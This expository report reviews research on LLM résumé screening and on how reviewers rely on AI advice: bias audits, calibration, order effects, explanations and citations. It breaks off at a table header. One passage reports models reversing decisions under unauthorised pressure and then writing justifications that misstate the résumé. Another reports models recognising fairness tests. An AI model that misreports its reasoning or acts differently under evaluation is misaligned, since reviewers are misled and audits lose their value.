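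A high score on equal pairs does not show that a tool can identify the better candidate, because a tool that always declared a tie would score 100% on these pairs and 0% on unequal ones. Similarly, a tool that gives every file the same confidence can be calibrated but useless. Llama 3.3 70B had a milder form of this problem, as it handled equal pairs well but often failed to recognise the better candidate in unequal ones.

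The wording of the prompt can shift a model from one kind of error to the other. When the researchers reworded their prompt by hand, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on unequal pairs for software jobs fell from 96% to 69%, while its accuracy on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%, mainly because it declared ties more readily. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on unequal pairs fell only from 97% to 95%. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's result on either test without the other result and the exact prompt.

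### One résumé, six kinds of answer

Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model to assess job applicants: a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer, hospital manager and orthopaedic surgeon. Four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, assessed each résumé 20 times.

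The first three rows of the table show the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's assessment fell after the researchers removed three required qualifications. The fourth row gives the cutoff score that best separated the résumés a model shortlisted from the ones it rejected. The last row gives the average of that cutoff's accuracy on shortlisted résumés and its accuracy on rejected ones.

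| | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted less often | 5 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Lower rating (1–5) | 10 | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| Lower score (0–100) | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Best-matching cutoff | 53 | 73 | 56 | 73 |
| Accuracy of that cutoff | 91.8% | 78.4% | 98.7% | 79.9% |

Removing qualifications from a résumé lowered its score far more reliably than it changed the verdict. For the backend engineer job, MiniMax gave an average score of 72 to the full résumé and 59.5 to the version missing three required qualifications, but still shortlisted the weaker version in every run. Both scores are above 53, the cutoff that best matches its verdicts. An employer who saw only the verdict would not have learned that any qualifications were missing.

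The same score can mean different things depending on the model. A score of 60 is above the cutoff that fits MiniMax's verdicts but well below the one that fits DeepSeek's, so a firm that switched models and kept its cutoff would change which applicants get through. Roy and colleagues describe this as poor calibration, though they compared two kinds of answer from the same model rather than stated probabilities with outcomes. Their result shows that the scale is arbitrary, but not which cutoff would select people who do well in the job.

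The checklist requires the model to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, which should make missing requirements obvious. All four models reliably detected the preferred qualifications that the researchers had added, but detection of missing requirements ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. The models thus did worst at checking that nothing essential is absent, which is the task a recruiter would most want to hand over.

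A single score also doesn't show how much each requirement counts. For the backend job, the employer had listed both SQL and automated testing as required. Removing the evidence of SQL lowered GPT-OSS's score by about 20 points and DeepSeek's by about 4, while removing the evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek's score by about 2. If a requirement is mandatory, the employer has to write that into the screening rule, because otherwise the model's weighting determines how much it counts.

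When the models compared candidates directly, their choices also depended on the order of presentation. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. In rankings of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to win when it came last. The direction of this effect varies between set-ups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a different audit, found a small advantage for candidates at the top of the list. An employer can guard against order effects in either direction by showing the model each pair in both orders and treating a changed winner as a tie.

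Roy and colleagues also tested what happened when people without the necessary authority tried to influence a decision, and whether the stated reasons still matched the résumé afterwards. Explicit permission rules usually, but not always, prevented such influence. The decision reversed in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and in all 93 the justification contained a new problem, such as marking a missing requirement as met. In the 2,098 comparisons where the decision held, 8 justifications contained a new problem. A recruiter who read only the rationale for a reversed decision could believe that the applicant met every requirement, and would have to check the résumé to discover the error.

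### Who gets selected and who gets misjudged

Audits of group differences use two measures that are easy to confuse, the selection rate and the error rate. The selection rate is the share of a group that a tool selects. The error rate is the share of decisions about the group's members that the tool gets wrong, which can be calculated only when the right answers are known.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each could do the job. A tool shortlists 50 men, of whom 45 are capable, and 50 women, of whom 30 are capable. It selects men and women at the same rate but rejects 10% of the capable men and 40% of the capable women. If 60 of the men and 30 of the women were capable instead, a tool that made no errors would select men at twice the rate of women. As with the two offices and their false-alarm rates, equality on one measure can rule out equality on another.

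When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, white men had the lowest selection rates overall, though GPT-5 selected the groups at nearly equal rates. The gaps shrank or reversed for a German-speaking sales job, possibly because of the language requirement.

When the models could declare a tie, choosing either of two equal candidates counted as an error. When an award or association made race and gender explicit, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of the relevant pairs and the other three groups in an average of 24%. When only the name gave a clue, the rates ranged from 10% to 12%. An audit that varies only names could therefore miss a gap that appears when applicants list professional associations.

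When candidates were unequally qualified, the models failed to choose the better one in 39% of pairs where the weaker candidate was a white man and 46% where it was a Black woman, with the other two groups in between. These errors favour the weaker candidate's group. Castleman and colleagues consider the rates similar. The rates are puzzlingly high given that the models' average error rate in the main test was only about 16%, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the rates themselves.

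The paper's appendix also reports that models favoured white over Black software engineers when they could declare ties, the reverse of the pattern under forced choice, but the race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures in all nine rows, which suggests a copying mistake. For nurse practitioners, where the figures don't have this problem, GPT-4o mini chose Black candidates in 42% of equal pairs and white candidates in 21%.

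Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias against minorities went too far. Whatever the cause, a preference between equally qualified people means that something other than their qualifications affected the result.

### Why name-swap audits disagree

Researchers have long tested employers by sending out identical applications under different names, and many have now done the same with language models. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) treated screening as a search problem, in which a model finds the résumés that best match a job description. In tests using more than 550 real résumés, three models favored white-associated names 85% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024). A small but consistent difference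 could produce that figure, since it measures how often a group was favored, not by how much.

For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100, with qualifications and names assigned at random. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the team's own summary of the published study, extends the test to five models. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower ones.

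Even these small average differences can affect who passes, because the model usually gave scores in multiples of five. An average gap of 0.3 points could mean that 6 applicants in 100 scored five points lower while the other 94 scored the same. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. The team estimated that Black men would then be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than comparable white men (about 140 fewer per 10,000), and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

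Small gaps also matter more if many employers use similar models, because the same people may then be rejected everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares callback rates across models from ten providers and estimates that systemic exclusion, meaning exclusion across the market, ranges from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group.

Part of the disagreement comes from how developers train the models. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and suggested that later training meant to correct bias was responsible. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) supports this by comparing models of the same design before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human norms. Demographic effects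 were small before this training and much larger after it, when the models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Such training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 had also gone through it when it gave Black men lower scores.

In some audits, the differences between groups varied by occupation or industry. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, found that GPT gave women lower scores for jobs held mostly by men, and people of colour lower scores in fields with more white workers. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, reported that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. But An and colleagues found higher scores for women both in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few.

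A model's stereotypes about an occupation don't always affect how it assesses applicants. When Roy and colleagues had four models invent names for orthopaedic surgeons, fewer than 0.3% were female. The same models showed little average difference by name when they scored résumés against a job description. Indian surnames associated with protected castes had no statistically significant effect. Among names common in the United States, only Nemotron showed significant gaps between groups. For example, it gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Some pairs of individual names also received very different scores. GPT-OSS scored identical résumés at 55 under one name and 78 under another. Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs afterwards from many comparisons, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

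Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question explains the conflicting results. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time and penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to look for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, but did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

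This is the best evidence so far that some current models treat names almost neutrally, but it applies to a narrow set-up. The prompts were minimal, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. In the résumé tests by Karvonen and Marks, gaps appeared only when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Pooling can also hide opposing effects. An and colleagues found an overall gap of only 0.07 points between Black and white candidates, because higher scores for Black women nearly offset lower scores for Black men.

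The models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one résumé under four names and later asked what the request had been for. The models' open-ended answers called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and in every such case the models had ranked the candidates as equal. However, they also always ranked the candidates as equal when the four differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing résumés of different quality, the open-ended answers called it a fairness test only 2% of the time.

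Mistakes in an audit's design can also produce false findings of bias. In one check, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. Vohra and Ravikiran then noticed that the two groups had received different applications in that part of the test. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

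The audits also differ in what they measured:

| Audit | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | How often each group's names came out ahead |
| An and colleagues | Differences in scores, and the pass rates they imply |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Differences in scores |
| *Monocultural Biases* | Callback rates |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Differences in ratings, selection rates and ranks |
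| Roy and colleagues | Differences in scores, by name |
| Castleman and colleagues | Selection rates among equals, and error rates among both equals and unequals |

All but the last measure selection rates or the scores that lead to selection. New York City's audit law is also based on selection rates. If a model accepts a résumé under one name and rejects it under another, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but a name swap can't show which. An employer needs to know because wrongly rejecting capable people from one group requires a different remedy from wrongly accepting unsuitable people from another.

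### Biases that develop during hiring

A name-swap audit tests each application separately, but a tool that remembers how its earlier choices turned out could develop a bias that no single application would reveal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this with a game that psychologists had already used on people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city, each time choosing among four applicants from invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and then learning whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know that.

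The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured how strongly each group ended up in particular types:

stratification = 2 − average over groups of H

H is the entropy, in bits, of a group's distribution across the four types. It is 2 for a group spread evenly over all four and 0 for a group in only one. Stratification is therefore 0 if every group is spread evenly, 1 if each is split equally between two types, and 2 if each has only one type. Random hiring gives about 0.25 because each group fills only about ten jobs, so its distribution is somewhat uneven by chance.

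Human players averaged 0.84, the leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors, even though they did better on a standard test of social bias. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that the researchers also tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also describes a model that stopped hiring members of a group as doctors after one member failed in that job.

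Ordinary checks would probably miss this sorting of groups into jobs. The group that ended up as janitors varied from run to run, so an average over many runs would show little bias against any particular group. The employer's results would also look good, because every group succeeds 90% of the time in every job. The simulation measures how a tool distributes groups across jobs, which is different from measuring selection rates for identical applicants or error rates.

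The models were also poor at learning real differences. In another version, each group had a 90% chance of success at the type of job it did best and lower chances, down to 75%, at the others. After 40 hires, the two models tested identified the best group for a job type 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of hires made no significant difference.

Real applications contain far more information than a group name, which probably weakens the effect. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced stratification by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. Telling the models to aim for diversity as well as successful hires worked best, and brought stratification in most of them below the level of random assignment. Wu and colleagues caution that this instruction can reduce the number of successful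 hires when groups really differ in their chances of success, for instance because of education.

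## Experiments on how confidence and explanations change reviewers' decisions

Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch a tool's mistakes. The reviewer usually sees the tool's stated confidence and reasons, which could help the reviewer notice errors or simply make the reviewer more likely to agree. Researchers have run experiments to find out which happens.

### How to tell whether a reviewer helps

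In the standard experiment, people answer a question alone, see a system's advice, and answer again. The researchers know the right answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong. They count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice (correct reliance), accept wrong advice (over-reliance), and reject right advice (under-reliance). People answer alone first because someone who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Some experiments instead compare one group that gets advice with another that doesn't.

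For a yes-or-no decision, the reviewer's final accuracy is

accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where a is the share of advice that is right, u is the share of right advice that the reviewer rejects, and o is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepts.

Suppose an expense tool is right about 80 files out of 100. The analyst accepts 64 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 74 files end up with the right decision. The vendor then adds persuasive reasons, and the analyst's acceptance rate rises by 10 percentage points for right and wrong recommendations alike. The analyst now accepts 72 right recommendations and rejects 8 wrong ones, so 80 files end up with the right decision. Accuracy has risen by six percentage points even though the analyst catches fewer errors, and accepting every recommendation without review would give the same accuracy.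 An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make an explanation look helpful when it has only made people more likely to accept any recommendation.

A reviewer improves on the tool's accuracy only by correcting more wrong recommendations than the right ones they overturn. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, a reviewer who corrects two of the five errors but overturns three right recommendations reduces the number of correct decisions to 94. The review could still be worthwhile if the two errors were wrongful sanctions and the three overturned recommendations concerned minor breaches.

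### Changing only the percentage

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of an AI's stated confidence not matching its accuracy. They asked 126 people online to say whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People got about 65% of such photos right without help. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos, each person judged thirty more without learning which answers were right.

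| Average stated confidence | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Rate of misuse (following wrong advice) | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of the people in the 80% group recognised that the AI was overconfident, and the three groups reported about the same trust in it, so a survey of user satisfaction would have missed the problem. In their account of warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues suggest making a system worse and seeing whether people trust it less. Li and colleagues instead kept accuracy fixed and changed only the stated confidence, and people's behaviour changed with it. Overstating confidence by ten points raised adoption from 57% to 70%, an effect a vendor could exploit.

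The experiment also shows that a confidence figure can help. Adding the 11.9-point gain to the unaided 65% gives about 77%, which is better than either the people or the AI alone. The AI in that group was calibrated only in the sense that its average confidence matched its accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of warnings in a second experiment with another 126 participants. They told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during the practice round. This time 74% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and misuse fell from 41% to 32%. But they also rejected more correct advice, so their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the earlier 7.2. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its stated confidence, although the answers were as good as before. The warning's wording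 may have contributed, because its example was an AI that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A company with enough past outcomes would do better to correct the confidence figures than to tell analysts to distrust them.

### What readers take from a written explanation

Many tools give reasons without a percentage, so readers have to judge from the text how reliable an answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. In the main experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared the readers'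 estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to readers.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
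| **AUC (0.5 is chance)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, wording matched to internal confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the overestimation probably arose because the researchers picked questions spread across all levels of internal confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of the full set, so a reader who expected its usual performance would have guessed too high. The difficulty of the questions can't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the measure of that ability, AUC, depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

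Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and a third kind, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", about nine. Readers trusted the long explanations most and the nine-word ones least. Across all three models, readers' AUC for telling correct from incorrect answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. An analyst who finds a three-paragraph rationale more convincing than a one-line one may therefore be responding only to its length.

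The researchers also had the models write explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They then kept only the readers' estimates for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this closed about 71% of the gap in calibration error between readers and model, and 65% of the gap in AUC. For PaLM 2, it closed 48% of the calibration gap and 35% of the AUC gap. For GPT-4o, the readers' calibration error fell below the model's, and about half of the AUC gap closed.

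These results come from selecting trials afterwards, so nobody used a system with matched wording. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement for GPT-3.5's readers was smaller but still clear, with a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649.

Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions better. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to find the right answer themselves. A finance analyst who sees "not sure" on a file, by contrast, can ask the employee who was at the dinner.

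### Explanations that support wrong advice

An explanation can also make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known early experiment on this. The tasks were classifying beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test, chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition.

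Seeing the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation, made people more accurate than either they or the AI were alone. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people shown the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

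The explanations for the logic questions most resemble a language model's rationale. A researcher condensed a test-preparation book's explanation of each right answer to a sentence or two, and wrote an equally short argument for each wrong answer. Readers therefore saw a reasonable-sounding case for whichever answer the AI gave, as the analyst does with the expense file.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to catch the cases where the AI was confident and wrong, and in those cases they saw an argument only for the AI's answer.

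Later studies of language models have mostly found similar results. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which supporting explanations caused over-reliance because people believed plausible text without checking its facts or logic. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations also strongly influenced how much people relied on the answers, while links to sources reduced over-reliance on wrong ones.

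### Biased advice about job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied whether people correct a hiring tool's racial bias. They recruited 575 people online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper, and got usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person.

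Each participant did one round without advice and three with simulated AI recommendations, which showed no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs, people without advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. With moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's preferences.

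The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer won't remove a tool's bias, but it doesn't show that reviewers accept obvious mistakes. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break the tie. Anyone who chose both recommended candidates and one of the other two qualified candidates ended up with a majority from the favoured group. Each participant also saw only one round of severe bias, so they had no chance to notice a pattern across many decisions. Real reviewers have the same difficulty when they handle files one at a time.

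Disliking the tool gave people little protection against its bias. Among people who called the recommendations poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates for high-status jobs still cut the chance of choosing mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it followed common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people are better at resisting a bias they recognise.

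Before the hiring task, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise often used in workplace bias training that measures how readily people link two ideas, here race and social status. Taking it first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by about 13%. Task order had a statistically significant effect in combination with job status, but no individual comparison was significant. The effect was also on people's choices in general, not specifically on their resistance to biased advice, and their test scores did not predict their decisions. Given these limits, an employer shouldn't rely on such a test as a safeguard.

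An older experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), measured accuracy using a task with right answers. Online workers read eight biographies and tried to pick the four people in a given profession, such as surgeons among physicians. Depending on the profession, unaided workers found 52% to 61% of the right people, a neural network found 79% to 89%, and workers with the network's advice found 61% to 70%. The advice helped, but workers overrode it so often that they did worse than the network alone.

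A simpler model based on word counts was about as accurate as the network, but workers followed 70% to 81% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 50% to 66% of the network's. The screen looked the same for both models and showed neither reasons nor confidence. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find the simpler model's choices easier to understand. The simpler model's bias also affected workers' decisions. It identified 16 percentage points fewer of the female surgeons than of the male ones, and workers who used it had the same gap, compared with 6 points for unaided workers.

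Peng and colleagues also tested advice chosen at random, and people followed some of it even when it was wrong. They agreed with 56% to 67% of the wrong recommendations, while unaided workers, who were right about 57% of the time, would have agreed with only about 43% by chance. Random advice did not significantly lower accuracy, because half of it was right and people's own judgement was only slightly better.

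### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Over-reliance is partly a sensible response to the effort of checking. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they are easy to understand, and that people use them more when accuracy pays better. Wilson and colleagues cite the same research as showing that explanations are more valuable on difficult tasks. This makes sense if people compare the effort of checking an explanation with that of solving the problem themselves.

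For a reviewer, checking is worth the effort if

cost of checking < q × d × L

where q is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, d is the share of errors that checking catches, and L is what an uncaught error costs the reviewer. Suppose one flag in five is wrong and an uncaught error costs the analyst 30 minutes of trouble later. Rebuilding the file from scratch would catch every error but take 10 minutes, more than the 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes it would save on average, so the analyst would do better to accept the flag unread. If the tool gives a reason that the analyst can check against a receipt in two minutes, and the check catches nine errors in ten, it saves 5.4 minutes and is worth doing.

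An explanation is therefore most useful when it points to evidence that settles the question, such as the date on the restaurant receipt. An explanation that a candidate "lacks strategic vision" helps much less, because testing that claim would mean reassessing the candidate. The formula also shows why an organisation can't rely on reviewers' self-interest to make them check: most of the harm from a wrongful sanction falls on the employee, so L may be small for the analyst.

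Some designs make errors easier to notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* identifies contradictions within an explanation as a cue that an answer is unreliable. A tool could produce such cues by running the same file several times and showing the analyst where the reasons conflict, but this would miss mistakes the model makes every time. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, reports that people rely less on answers in which a model expresses uncertainty in the first person, and that questions designed to make people reason about an answer help them spot flawed claims. If a tool expresses uncertainty about every file, though, people will probably also reject more of its correct answers, as they did after Li and colleagues' warning.

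Another approach is to make reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the tool's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by Steyvers and colleagues, call designs that make people think before accepting advice "cognitive forcing functions" and report that they can reduce over-reliance. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own first answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, but it held when they accounted for whether the person and the AI were right.

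Asking reviewers how confident they are after they have seen the AI's advice may be too late. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote plans with generative AI. A quarter of the plans submitted after advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, and people who relied more on the advice gained more confidence in both the AI and themselves. An analyst who has adopted the tool's reasoning may sincerely report having reached the same conclusion independently.

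Everyone in the city-photo experiment gave an answer before seeing the advice, and people still followed the inflated percentages, so deciding first isn't enough. Deciding first also takes time, because the analyst has to review each file properly before seeing the flag. It is most practical for serious cases, or for a random sample used to measure how often the analyst and the tool disagree.

### Professionals with money at stake

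Most of these participants were online workers with little reason to care about the result. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each right answer on the review tasks, and the AI was wrong 16% of the time. Before bonuses, a participant who caught every error would earn an average of only 0.8 cents more per review than one who accepted every recommendation. The study also offered bonuses of $0.50 or $1 for high overall accuracy, which no one could get by simply following the AI. A recruiter or compliance officer has more to lose, knows the job or the rules, and may have to defend the decision.

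Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were real people who had earlier done timed addition problems and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The human resources professionals' pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and the bankers' pay depended on how much a chosen applicant had repaid.

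Some professionals worked alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The screen showed an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally little. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. The advice still changed whom they favoured. Without AI, they preferred women to otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Discrimination by nationality persisted even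 with the fair AI.

Professionals may therefore rely on AI much less than online volunteers do and still pass on some of its bias. Professional experience doesn't necessarily explain the difference from Wilson and colleagues' results, because the designs also differed. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants for their preferences before showing them any recommendations, displayed grades instead of a simple recommendation, and told them about the risk of discrimination. The job was also artificial. Recruiters rarely hire people to add up numbers, and they may have doubted that the AI could predict who would do it well.

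Online experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for a difference between groups. An inflated percentage or a longer explanation can influence a compliance officer too, but the rate of misuse in a finance department is unlikely to be exactly 41%. How often the AI is wrong also matters. In the experiments on city photos, reviews and biographies, it was wrong in roughly 10% to 50% of cases. A reviewer who sees one error in a thousand files may stop looking for errors. When violations are rare, about 85% of a tool's flags can be wrong, and a reviewer may start dismissing them all.

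Most sessions in the experiments also lasted under half an hour, while an analyst may use the same tool for years. An analyst could learn from experience which flags to doubt, but only if someone tells them which decisions were right. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they lacked this feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

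## Evidence on citations, charts and dashboards

Citations, charts and dashboards can each help a reviewer in ways that a confidence percentage or a written rationale can't. A citation lets the analyst check a reason against the travel policy. A chart shows many cases at once, so it can reveal a pattern that no single file contains. A dashboard keeps such figures up to date, but it also makes a model's output look like a measurement. A bar labelled "violations this month" looks the same whether it counts proven breaches or files the tool has flagged.

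### How often people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. Online, 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

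Average trust in answers was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. People trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with relevant ones, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics.

The results don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that even random citations raised trust. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, which leaves random ones only about 0.13 points ahead of none. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings imply a standard error of roughly 0.11, so chance could easily produce that gap. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every difference look more certain than it is. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers citations that people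 had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so they may not have read the source. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked when they already had doubts. Checking a random citation did not noticeably reduce their trust in later answers.

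An analyst whose job is to examine claims would probably check citations more often than volunteers asking about whatever interested them. Links to sources also reduced over-reliance on wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Ding and colleagues did not record whether the answers were right, so their study can't show whether the extra trust was misplaced. But even the relevant citations came from a search run after the chatbot had written its answer, so the answer was not based on them, and the screen did not show this.

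### Whether the source supports the claim

A citation can be wrong in several ways. The expense tool might cite a policy section that doesn't exist or is about something else. It might also flag two rides at the same fare and cite the relevant section on duplicate claims, when that section only forbids submitting the same receipt twice. An analyst would have to read the section to notice that the rides are allowed.

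Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested for all three failures. They had 14 models search the web and write reports on 130 research questions. A program then collected the claims that had citations and fetched the cited pages, and an AI judge assessed whether each page was relevant and supported the claim. The table shows results for six of the models.

| | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
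|---|---|---|---|
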